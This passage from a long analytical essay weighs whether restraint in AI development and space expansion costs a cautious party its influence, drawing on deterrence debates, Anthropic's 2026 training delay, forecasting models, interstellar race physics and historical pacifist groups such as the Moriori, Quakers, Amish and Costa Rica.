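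Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the most important advances may be invisible from outside. Satellites can count data centres but can't detect a better algorithm. Rivals could therefore fail to stop a real breakthrough, or start a war over one that never happened. Hendrycks has defended the proposal partly on the ground that deterrence can work without a perfectly clear line. That seems true of deterrence in general, since nuclear powers have often been vague about what they would fight over. It is less reassuring when one successful attempt would bring permanent control. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of detecting and stopping each attempt, and leaders make five independent attempts, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

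### Could AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

States that fail to stop a rival's AI project would still have their nuclear weapons. The rival would have to make those weapons useless for its lead to be decisive.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), consider three ways AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. It might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, break into the systems leaders use to order a launch, or greatly improve missile defences. They think all three will remain hard. The ocean is vast and noisy, the defender can use AI to hide, and no attacker can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. An attacker would also need to be nearly certain of success, because a few surviving warheads could kill millions of its people.

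If a country has ten nuclear-armed submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each, the attacker has only a 60 per cent chance of sinking them all. Defences that stop 90 per cent of 200 warheads still let 20 through. The submarine figure assumes that the ten attempts succeed or fail independently, which is the most doubtful part of the case for optimism. A sensor that reveals one submarine might reveal every other submarine of the same design, and the chance of sinking all ten could then be close to 95 per cent. The attacker would still be risking its cities on a method it had never used in war.

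Nuclear weapons can let a country keep a large share of influence even if it would lose a war. Under the bargaining rule that Skaperdas uses, a country with a 1 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 90 per cent of everything can expect about 45 per cent of the total. If AI reduced the destruction to 20 per cent without changing the odds, that share would fall to about 11 per cent. A country that would obviously never launch its weapons would get less.

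Winter-Levy and Lalwani also worry that if states merely feared their nuclear weapons were becoming vulnerable, they might build more or prepare to launch at the first warning. A lead in AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely without giving the leading state any control. And even a deterrent that always prevented invasion would not stop a rival from growing faster.

### Anthropic's pledge and its delay

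Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has tried to be careful while staying near the front of the AI race. In 2023 it promised not to train more powerful systems unless it already had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop even if others did not, arguing that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. Its new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic still said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

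This is close to what the race model recommends, since only a leader can give up some of its lead for safety. The weakness is that a company judging its own position can nearly always find a rival that might be ahead. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, understood the reasons for the change but feared that danger could now build up gradually, without any single moment that raises an alarm.

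Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he wanted the field to slow down, and announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from enormous amounts of data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and is mainly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident caused the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it needed to.

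Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

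*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an earlier version of the model. That version predicts when AI will do all of a developer's coding by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. It then tracks AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, until AI can replace human researchers. After that, progress speeds up if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The speed of research depends on labour, taste and the computing power available for experiments. Postponing one training run leaves all three in place, which probably explains why the estimated delay is so short.

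Only some of the model's numbers come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the model ignores how AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI progress. Changing one guess can also move the forecast a long way. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI is slower to learn which results will hold up in real use, and AI that outperforms top experts arrived in February 2029 instead of June 2027. The 2 to 3 days is therefore a rough estimate, but it would have to be about 17 times too low for the true figure to be six weeks.

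The model isn't designed to estimate how the delay affects Anthropic's position. It takes the growth of computing power as fixed, so it can't represent a company that earns less because its new AI model is late and then buys fewer chips. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate, but a rough range is possible. If Anthropic's lead over its closest rival is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90 days, a delay that sets its own progress back by 2.5 days gives it about a 3 per cent chance of losing first place. The chance rises to 47 per cent if it loses the full six weeks. First place may not bring much influence unless the race is winner-takes-all.

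Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after Dario Amodei's essay came out. But the essay also proposed legislation that would slow Anthropic's competitors too, so the rise can't be attributed to the delay.

Caution may make up for some of the delay it causes. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that rivals copied those practices when candidates told them so. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. A steady developer that avoids such trouble could finish no later than a reckless one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked, more cynically,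 whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the next stage of work, in which case the delay might have barely slowed it.

### Does cheap restraint achieve anything?

Anthropic will also try a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model separately and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. A short wait does more than a six-week postponement because it applies to every new model, so the losses build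 up, as they did with the repeated approvals discussed earlier.

Longer delays require larger sacrifices. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects to delay the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that developers could delay an explosion in AI progress by about a year if they used no more than 15 per cent of their computing power to make AI more capable. The company in its example starts at 64 per cent. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

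In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by still racing itself, and that its safety standards are much too low. The case for staying in the race is that somebody worse would otherwise win it. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with made-up odds. If things would go well 80 per cent of the time with Anthropic in front but only 60 per cent with anyone else in front, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome unless it made the other companies careful enough to raise their 60 per cent above 80. The argument is sound, but every company that thinks itself more careful than the rest can use it.

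The disadvantage of slowing down also depends on who does it. A close rival can overtake a single company within weeks, but a whole country may be able to slow down for longer without losing its lead. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American laboratory might have 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart and do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI was equally good. If it stopped all research for six weeks, it could make up the lost ground within about seven weeks of restarting. This assumes that China doesn't gain computing power or steal the laboratory's work in the meantime. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slower American progress would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. This could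 reduce how much of its lead the United States loses by slowing down.

Lifland doubts that a lead of this kind gives enough time to make AI safe. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks from AI very small, and he seems to think a domestic slowdown could achieve most of that reduction. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, the restraint that Anthropic or the United States can exercise alone without falling behind is too little to make AI safe, even if it barely affects their influence.

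## Is space a fixed prize for whoever arrives first?

Nearly all the matter and energy that people could ever use lies beyond Earth. The supply is finite and almost none of it has an owner, so whoever claims it may hold most of the influence there will ever be. Even a slowdown of many years, which Lifland thinks safe AI requires, is very short compared with the life of a galaxy, so how much a principal loses by delay depends on whether those resources will still be unclaimed when it reaches them.

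### Waiting together and waiting alone

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second of delay in colonizing space prevents about 10^29 lives. He used a rough count of 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed that computers powered by one star could carry out 10^42 operations a second. Simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second by his estimate, so the supercluster could support 10^38 simulated people at a time. If people kept biological bodies and ten billion of them lived around each star, the loss would still be more than 10^13 lives a second.

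Bostrom nevertheless argued for safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction would waste all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He made a partial exception for people who care mainly about those alive now. They have more reason to hurry, because people alive today might die before they could benefit.

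Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Light leaving Earth today will never reach anything beyond a boundary called the event horizon. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), puts the radius of the region that people can still affect at about 16.5 billion light-years. Relative to the galaxies, the boundary moves inward by about one light-year a year, so the region loses roughly one part in 5.5 billion of its volume each year. Waiting 30 years would put about one in 180 million reachable galaxies out of reach.

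These figures support Christiano, who thought that decades hardly matter when astronomical events take "millions of millennia". Competition from aliens wouldn't change this much. If we and a distant civilisation were expanding towards each other at nearly the speed of light, a ten-year delay on our side would move the meeting point by about five light-years.

But Christiano's argument compares everyone leaving early with everyone leaving late. If half of humanity leaves immediately and the other half waits 30 years, the total still shrinks by at most one part in 180 million, but the half that waited might find everything already claimed. Because the argument is about the size of the total, a restrained principal can't rely on it for assurance about its own share.

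### Who would get the solar system?

The first claims will probably be within the solar system. Davidson argues that a country could make a temporary lead in growth permanent by claiming most of the sun's energy before others caught up. If it had 90 per cent of world output and claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, the other countries could later match its technology and still have only a ninth of its resources. *How to make the future better* extends this concern to companies, and notes that the winner might not need military force.

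In that example the country only makes its existing share permanent. Davidson is unsure whether it could also enlarge its share. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get 60 per cent of the new resources, or more than 90 per cent. The other countries would have good reason to resist if they expected to end up powerless, though the leader might win them over with a binding promise to respect their sovereignty. In the ratio formula for contests, a country that makes 60 per cent of the effort wins 90 per cent of the prize if the decisiveness is about 5.4.

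Machines that build copies of themselves could let whoever starts first take nearly all of the prize. If each party's solar collectors double in number every year and one party starts five years early, it will have 32 times as many as its rival when they run out of room, or 97 per cent of the total. Outsiders could easily underestimate this growth because most of it comes late. In a 2013 plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg for taking apart Mercury to build collectors, the mining lasts about 31 years and the last four produce 99 per cent of the material. A rival following a similar plan four years behind would have about 1 per cent of the material it needed when the leader finished.

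A late starter can catch up by starting bigger. Sending 32 times as much equipment would cancel the five-year lead, and a large country might be able to afford that even if a small company couldn't. Arriving first doesn't guarantee possession either. A rival could place its collectors nearer the sun, where they would catch the light before it reached the earlier ones, and the two sides could keep moving inward until the heat destroyed their equipment. A lead would become permanent only if the leader could stop others from doing this, by law or by force.

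The law is unclear. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national appropriation "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, which quotes this phrase, describes a fierce dispute over what it allows. The United States has let its companies keep what they mine in space since 2015. The treaty also gives states jurisdiction over their own equipment and lets them require notice before anyone visits their bases on the Moon, so a state could control a site without owning it. That could matter soon, because the Moon typically has fewer than ten prime sites for any given purpose, each a few kilometres across.

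Companies may get to such places before governments do. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) describes a space economy worth more than $600 billion, in which firms such as SpaceX no longer just carry out missions for states. A government that reads the treaty strictly and tells its companies to leave the Moon alone could lose the best sites to one that reads it loosely. *how to make the future better* suggests postponing widespread mining and settlement to keep options open. By Ord's figures, a shared postponement would sacrifice almost nothing, which makes it a much better option than waiting alone.

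### Would a race burn up the prize?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that competing settlers would use a growing share of the resources they reached to keep expanding. In his model, settlers travel short distances, and each settlement sends out the next. Settlements that use the most resources to send settlers out quickly reach the next star first, so after many generations those at the frontier descend from the ones that kept the least for themselves.

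Wei Dai drew on Hanson in the dispute with Greenblatt over whether the long-run contest is close to unit-sum, and offered a small model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. A burns an amount *a* of its holdings in the race and B burns *b*, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned:

A's final holdings = 0.5 − a + a / (a + b)

If A burns slightly more, it loses that amount and gains b/(a + b)² times that amount from the second galaxy. A should stop when this multiple has fallen to 1. B faces the same choice, so a and b are equal and the multiple is 1/(4a), which reaches 1 when each player has burned 0.25, half of what it owned. Each wins half of the second galaxy and finishes with 0.75, whereas each would have had 1 if they had agreed to split it.

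Wei Dai considered only this symmetric case. The table adds a restrained player, on the assumption that its rival then chooses the response that leaves the rival with the most.

| | Restrained player ends with | Rival ends with | Restrained player's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree to split | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Both race as hard as pays | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Restrained player burns a tenth of its holdings | 0.67 | 1.10 | 38% |
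| Restrained player burns nothing | 0.50 | almost 1.50 | 25% |

A player that burns a tenth of its holdings ends up only about 10 per cent poorer than if it had raced in earnest, while its rival ends up nearly 50 per cent richer. Restraint saves resources here, but most of the saving goes to the rival.

Greenblatt doubted that real races would look like this. He thought a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources would be enough to launch a huge number of probes at close to top speed, so burning more wouldn't help, but he said he hadn't looked into it seriously and might be completely wrong. Armstrong and Sandberg's work supports his claim that launching probes would take few resources. *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) is named for roughly the time the sun takes to give out enough energy to launch small self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. Sandberg's later report, *Space races*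 (2018), assumes that an advanced civilisation could turn matter entirely into energy. One solar system would then be enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes, at 96 per cent of the speed of light, to each of the roughly 10^22 stars in the reachable universe.

Extra speed also becomes expensive very quickly. The next table shows a journey of 10 million light-years.

| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Energy to launch each kilogram (0.9 = 1) | Journey time in years |
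|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 11.11 million |
| 0.99 | 4.7 | 10.10 million |
| 0.999 | 16.5 | 10.01 million |
| 0.9999 | 54 | 10.001 million |

The last step more than triples the energy and saves 9,000 years out of 10 million. Nobody would use that much energy merely to start using a galaxy sooner. A group racing a rival might, because arriving one year earlier could win it the whole galaxy. Sandberg finds that if two groups leave together and can see each other's plans, the richer one takes everything by copying its rival's list of targets and sending each probe slightly faster. A group with 51 per cent of the resources at the start would then win all the new ones, and even a small loss during the period of growth could leave a group with none.

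Physical limits should eventually stop rival groups from using ever more energy to make their probes faster. At extreme speeds, a grain of dust hits a probe like a bomb, and thin interstellar gas acts as a beam of radiation. Once both groups have reached the highest speed their probes can survive, more energy per probe gives no advantage, although each extra probe still adds a chance of winning. Sandberg concludes that expansion would use only a small part of the resources it reached. Wei Dai replied that racers could still devote large amounts of resources to additional ships and armed escorts. Ships might also be able to cross only to nearby galaxies, in which case every new galaxy would start another race, as in Hanson's account. Greenblatt seems closer to the truth if probes can travel very far in one jump, and Wei Dai if they can't.

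### Can a late starter catch up?

If there is still room to go faster, a principal that leaves late can overtake. Its probe arrives first when:

distance / rival's speed > delay + distance / own speed

Suppose a rival launches a probe ten years earlier at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Within about 990 light-years, no later probe can catch it, even at light speed. To be first to a target 100,000 light-years away, about the width of the Milky Way, the late starter needs 0.6 per cent more energy per kilogram launched than the rival. For the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, it needs about 0.02 per cent more. Most of the universe is much further away, so a late starter could in principle make up a ten-year delay with almost no extra energy.

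Sandberg similarly argues that groups expecting better technology soon may do well to wait, because over a billion light-years, a speed gain of a billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. He also shows how a weaker group could beat a careless stronger one. In his example, a group with 80 per cent of the solar system's resources heads straight for a destination 200 light-years away and takes 240 years. The other group would need about 360 years if it also went straight there, but it can arrive in as little as 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. It has to spend between 7 and 40 years gathering them.

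The same strategy works against a late starter. While the cautious party is still deliberating, its rival can claim the stars within a few hundred light-years and use them to launch faster probes at everything else. The late starter also can't overtake if both sides are travelling at the highest speed their probes can survive. Greenblatt's point that probes need few resources is therefore only partly reassuring. If every party has the resources to reach top speed, a race wastes very little, but a party that leaves ten years late still reaches every destination ten years after its rival.

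A ten-year lead might not be long enough for the first arrival to secure a system. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that a probe would need about 40 years to put a new system's resources to use, so a rival that arrived ten years after the first could find a settlement still too small to defend itself.

### Rivals that want only to expand

In Wei Dai's race, both players would gladly sign an agreement to stop burning resources. Carlsmith worries about competitors who wouldn't sign because they have "locust-like" values, meaning they want growth and consumption for their own sake. Someone who wants to make paperclips won't burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner, because most of the paperclips would be lost. A competitor with locust-like values would burn it, because it doesn't want the galaxy for anything else.

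If one player in Wei Dai's model is a locust that burns everything it owns, the other does best by burning about 0.21. The locust then ends with 0.71 and the other player with 0.59. The locust has less than it would have had after an ordinary race, but it holds 55 per cent of what remains and will use all of that in the next race.

Whether anyone could bargain with a locust depends on what it values. If it wants territory, the other player could offer it three-quarters of the second galaxy in return for not racing. The locust would gain more territory than it would have won by racing, and the other player would keep 0.75 instead of 0.59. The drawback is that the locust would also keep its original holdings and be stronger next time. But Carlsmith has in mind a locust that values the burning itself, and no division of the galaxy will satisfy that kind.

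Greenblatt thinks such values are unlikely to be common. Carlsmith worries that competition might produce them anyway, because agents that come to want power for its own sake have an edge over those that want it for something else. He acknowledges that the size of this edge depends on physics. If a hundredth of a galaxy's energy is enough to reach top speed, a locust gains nothing by burning the rest.

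A commenter on his talk estimated about an 80 per cent chance that space favours defenders, and inferred that leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value. That seems too optimistic, because a strong defence protects the galaxies a party already holds but not those the locusts reach first.

### Could anyone take a galaxy from its owner?

Beren Millidge argued in a 2025 essay that war between galaxies is defence-dominant, meaning that holding a galaxy takes far fewer resources than capturing it. He imagined two equally advanced civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, and considered three ways one could attack the other.

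Lasers fired from 2.5 million light-years away would strike without warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But the attacker would see targets where they were 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could predict the motion of stars and planets well enough to hit them, but not the motion of billions of small habitats that keep changing course at random.

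Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they are slower than light. A defender that saw one leave Andromeda at 90 per cent of light speed would have about 280,000 years to prepare, and pushing it off course would be enough. Invasion ships would have to brake on arrival, which would make them easy to see, and then fight an enemy whose factories were all nearby.

The physics has drawn criticism. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of Millidge's essay, finds that his lasers wouldn't work as he described. A beam spreads as it travels:

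radius of spot = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / width of laser array

A laser using infrared light of one micrometre would need an array about 100 million kilometres wide, two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the sun, to hit a spot 300 kilometres in radius from Andromeda. Millidge had imagined an array thousands of kilometres wide. The review overcorrects, giving a width at least a thousand times greater than its own formula requires. Millidge's civilisations also build groups of telescopes a hundred times as wide as the distance from Earth to the sun, so they could perhaps build the larger laser too. Anyone who stays on a planet would still be in danger.

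The reviewer also rejects his idea of sheltering behind black holes, because their gravity bends light and can focus it on whatever is hiding there. The reviewer's objection that deflecting a projectile takes a lot of energy is weaker. The reviewer estimates that pushing a billion-kilogram projectile aside would take about 10^20 joules, but accelerating it to 90 per cent of light speed takes about 10^26 joules, a million times as much. The reviewer accepts that defence probably wins between galaxies, since poor aim hurts the attacker more.

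A more damaging criticism is that Millidge assumed the two sides were equal, when a restrained principal might face an enemy with far more resources. Suppose that capturing a star system takes five times the resources needed to hold it. A party with more than a sixth of all resources could then hold out against everyone else combined. If the ratio were a thousand to one, a tenth of 1 per cent would be enough. Nobody knows the true ratio, and an attacker that hated its victim might be willing to lose more than it gained.

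Safety would also require a particular way of life. Millidge's ideal defender has no fixed centres, keeps its population scattered and moving, and tracks every object of any size that enters its galaxy. People who insisted on living on planets, or refused to run surveillance on that scale, would give up much of the advantage.

### When the first division lasts

If defence is as strong as Millidge thinks, a restrained principal that secures a reasonable share can expect to keep it and to face few decisive conflicts afterwards, however ruthless its neighbours are. But the same strength would protect a rival that had taken nearly everything by leaving a few years earlier, so long-run influence would depend more on how space was first divided and less on later conflict.

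That division will begin at distances where defence is weakest. Millidge gives the defender only a small advantage between neighbouring stars, and expects short wars when two groups reach the same galaxy at about the same time. In orbit around Earth, some military writers think attackers have the edge, because satellites have nowhere to hide and are far from their supplies. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls this a misperception, and warns that it pushes states into an arms race by making reassurance look pointless. Even if he is right about satellites, an unfinished swarm of solar collectors could be much easier to wreck than a settled galaxy.

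A cautious principal could try to claim resources early and decide later what to do with them. Its probes might occupy distant galaxies and wait while people at home worked out what they wanted, which would preserve what Christiano called flexible influence. The principal could then deliberate slowly about its aims with little loss. Claiming resources early would not help a principal that was slow because it didn't yet trust its AI, since the probes would have to act alone for millions of years and a mistake in their design might be impossible to correct.

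Agreements face the same difficulty. Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce coordination over such distances, so the parties would have to settle the rules before their probes left. A restrained country has the most bargaining power while it can still reach its rivals' factories and launch sites.

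## What has happened to groups that refused to fight?

Groups on Earth that refuse to fight can sometimes rely on someone else's soldiers, although there may be nobody able to enforce an agreement between galaxies. Some of these groups have flourished for centuries and others have lost nearly everything, depending more on who protected them than on how strictly they kept their principles.

### The Moriori

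The Moriori are the first people of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of mainland New Zealand. Their ancestors arrived between about 1000 and 1400, according to the New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020). Soon afterwards, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua forbade killing, and for centuries Moriori largely kept his law and ostracised people who broke it. They were safe from outsiders because the islands were so remote. In 1791 a British ship was blown off course to the islands, and its crew shot a man in a misunderstanding over a fishing net. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, the elders thought Moriori were partly responsible and devised a ritual for greeting future visitors.

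In late 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed from Wellington on a British ship. They had heard that the islands were good for settlement and believed Moriori would offer little resistance. Nunuku's law may therefore have helped cause the attack. The settlers arrived weak from the crowded voyage, and Moriori nursed them back to health. The settlers then began to walk across the land to claim it, and killed the few people who resisted.

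About 1,000 Moriori met for three days in early 1836 to decide how to respond to the Māori invaders. The younger men wanted to fight, pointing out that Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders Torea and Tapata urged them to obey Nunuku's law, and the council decided to offer peace and share the land. When people went home to their villages, the invaders attacked. They killed about 300 Moriori, a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* records that Moriori were later proud that they had not killed a single Māori.

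E-Tangata's *Moriori* (2023), an account from the Moriori side, puts the population at about 1,700 in 1835. By the early 1860s only 100 to 160 people remained, depending on the count. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, about four-fifths of them after the first killings. The captors worked their slaves brutally and forbade them to marry or have children. European diseases killed many Moriori and also killed Māori. The elders attributed other deaths to *kongenge*, or despair.

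The effect of the council's decision is hard to know. The invaders had muskets and recent experience of war. If we guess that this made each of them as effective as four Moriori, the ratio formula for contests, with a decisiveness of 2, gives Moriori a 20 per cent chance of keeping the islands had they fought. Even a losing fight might have won them better terms, because the invaders would have had a reason to bargain. They had no such reason to accept an offer from people who had already ruled out fighting.

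Britain could have protected the Moriori, and knew that they were in danger. In 1836 James Busby, its representative in New Zealand, warned the authorities in New South Wales that he feared "extermination or enslavement", but the authorities did nothing. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 but had no official there until 1855, and the local magistrate proclaimed the end of Moriori slavery only in 1863. In 1870 a land court awarded 97.3 per cent of the land to Ngāti Mutunga, most of whom had already returned to the mainland. The court reasoned that whoever occupied land in 1840 had the strongest claim to it, so British law confirmed the conquest.

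Moriori descendants were still living in the Chathams and on the mainland when Tommy Solomon died in 1933, though many people thought the Moriori had died out with him. Some descendants had hidden their identity to avoid stigma. By 2020 the Moriori trust had about 2,000 registered members, more than the Moriori population in 1835. Moriori have built a new meeting place on the main island and are reviving their language, one of whose last speakers died in 1900. Their settlement with the government, which includes an apology, took legal effect in 2022, according to the National Indigenous Times' *Pacific cultures*. Moriori have kept their commitment to peace, but they never regained most of their land.

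### Pennsylvania's Quakers

William Penn, an English Quaker, received Pennsylvania from King Charles II in 1681. Quakers, who believe that war is wrong, controlled the colony's elected Assembly for most of the next 75 years. Pennsylvania had no compulsory militia and was mostly at peace with the Lenape, the people whose land it occupied. When London asked for military funds, the Assembly sometimes voted money "for the King's use" and avoided asking how he would spend it.

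Along with goodwill, the Quakers' safety depended on the British forces that stood between the colony and France, and on distance, since most Quakers lived near Philadelphia, far from the frontier. In 1755 Lenape warriors, who had lost land to a fraudulent deal by Penn's sons, joined the French and began killing frontier settlers. The governor declared war on them in April 1756 and offered rewards for scalps. Six Quakers resigned from the Assembly that June, and others declined to stand again in the autumn, so Quakers lost their majority. They were also under pressure from London, where officials were considering an oath that would have kept Quakers out of office.

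These Quakers lost political power, but they kept their farms, businesses and meeting houses because other people defended the colony. They also kept some influence, including over the beliefs of the people they relied on for defence. Quaker merchants paid for peace talks with the Lenape, which contributed to a treaty in 1758. That same year, Philadelphia's Quakers began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and nine of the twelve men who founded Britain's main campaign against the slave trade in 1787 were Quakers.

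Pacifists without a protector fared much worse in the same region. In 1782 Pennsylvania militiamen killed 96 Lenape at Gnadenhütten, in what is now Ohio. The victims had joined the Moravian church and refused to take part in the war, and they offered no resistance when they were attacked. Their principles were close to the Quakers', but no government defended them or punished the killers.

### The Amish

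The Amish, a Christian group known for using horses and buggies, also refuse military service. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that their North American population grew from 318,390 in 2017 to 421,200 in June 2026. Few outsiders join, but Amish families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as adults.

The same page gives a doubling time of about 20 years, but its own figures imply 22. Church districts, which usually contain 20 to 40 households, doubled faster, every 19 years, because the average district became smaller. Donnermeyer's *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish* (2015) notes that people often quote a doubling time without saying where it came from, and that some estimates use the number of districts as a stand-in for population. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*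 lists 200 districts in 1951 and 3,115 in 2025, which also works out to a doubling every 19 years.

If the Amish doubled every 22 years for two more centuries, they would number about 230 million. This isn't a forecast, but it shows how much a group can gain without force if somebody protects it. The Amish pay taxes that help fund the American police and soldiers who protect them. When the United States last conscripted soldiers, it let Amish men do civilian work instead. In 1972 its Supreme Court let Amish children leave school after the eighth grade.

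European governments treated people with similar beliefs very differently. Sixteenth-century authorities executed perhaps 2,000 or more Anabaptists, from whom the Amish descend. The last Amish congregation in Europe merged with a Mennonite one in 1937. Large families therefore can't fully explain Amish success.

A group can also grow in number without gaining much influence. The Amish make up about one in 900 people in the United States and Canada, and most of them avoid politics and higher education. They have a lot of control over their own communities but almost none over whether their country goes to war or builds a dangerous technology. If the government stopped protecting them, they would have little power to reverse that decision.

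### Costa Rica without an army

In 1948 Costa Rica's former president Rafael Calderón lost an election, his party annulled the result, and José Figueres won the short civil war that followed. That December, Figueres announced the abolition of the army, mainly for reasons other than pacifism. *A Farewell to Arms* (Abarca and Ramírez-Varas, 2025) explains that his government had wanted to rebuild its forces, but the United States was reluctant to let it buy weapons unless Figueres said what they were for and stopped trying to overthrow nearby dictators. The army also opposed the government's economic plans.

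Calderón invaded from Nicaragua the same month, with help from its dictator, Anastasio Somoza. Costa Rica invoked the Rio Treaty, under which an attack on one American state counts as an attack on all. It invoked the treaty again in January 1955, when Somoza backed another invasion. The United States then sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. Abarca and Ramírez-Varas believe both invasions would have succeeded without the treaty.

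Costa Ricans did some of the fighting themselves. The Tico Times' *No Army in Costa Rica* (2025) quotes Carlos Alberto Ramirez, who fought in 1955 and says "God save us from an army." Costa Rica gave up its standing army, but its constitution lets it raise troops to defend itself, and it keeps a small civil guard. Truthdig's *The Persistent Myth of Costa Rica’s Demilitarization* argues that the country's police have long had a military character and that American counterinsurgency programmes helped shape it.

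Abarca and Ramírez-Varas estimated the economic effect of abolishing the army by comparing Costa Rica with a "synthetic" Costa Rica, a weighted average of other Latin American countries. They chose the weights so that the average resembled the real Costa Rica between 1920 and 1949 in schooling, exports, number of cars and other respects. Central American countries received more than 80 per cent of the weight, and Chile and Uruguay received the rest. All of these countries kept their armies, so the average suggests how Costa Rica might have grown if it had done the same.

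Between 1950 and 2010, income per person grew by 2.28 per cent a year in the real country and 1.46 per cent in the synthetic one. Over 60 years, that difference makes income per person about 62 per cent higher in the real country. With four other ways of building the comparison, the gain was between 35 and 69 per cent. Abarca and Ramírez-Varas also applied the method to countries that had kept their armies, and none showed a similar lasting gain. When they pretended that the abolition had happened in 1945, the gap still opened only after 1950.

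These tests make it likely that something changed in Costa Rica around 1950, but they can't show that it was the loss of the army. The civil war had just ended, and the country also adopted a new constitution and nationalised its banks. Several of the comparison countries later had terrible civil wars, which would make Costa Rica look good by comparison whatever it had done. But those wars can't explain the whole gap, because Costa Rica was already pulling ahead between 1950 and 1970, before the worst of them.

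The money saved on soldiers was probably a small part of the benefit. Public security took 14 per cent of government spending in 1948, and government spending was about 9 per cent of national output in 1950, so the army used little more than 1 per cent of output. Spending on education, health and infrastructure rose from 2.6 per cent of output in 1950 to 13.4 per cent in 1974, and the old army budget could have paid for less than an eighth of that increase.

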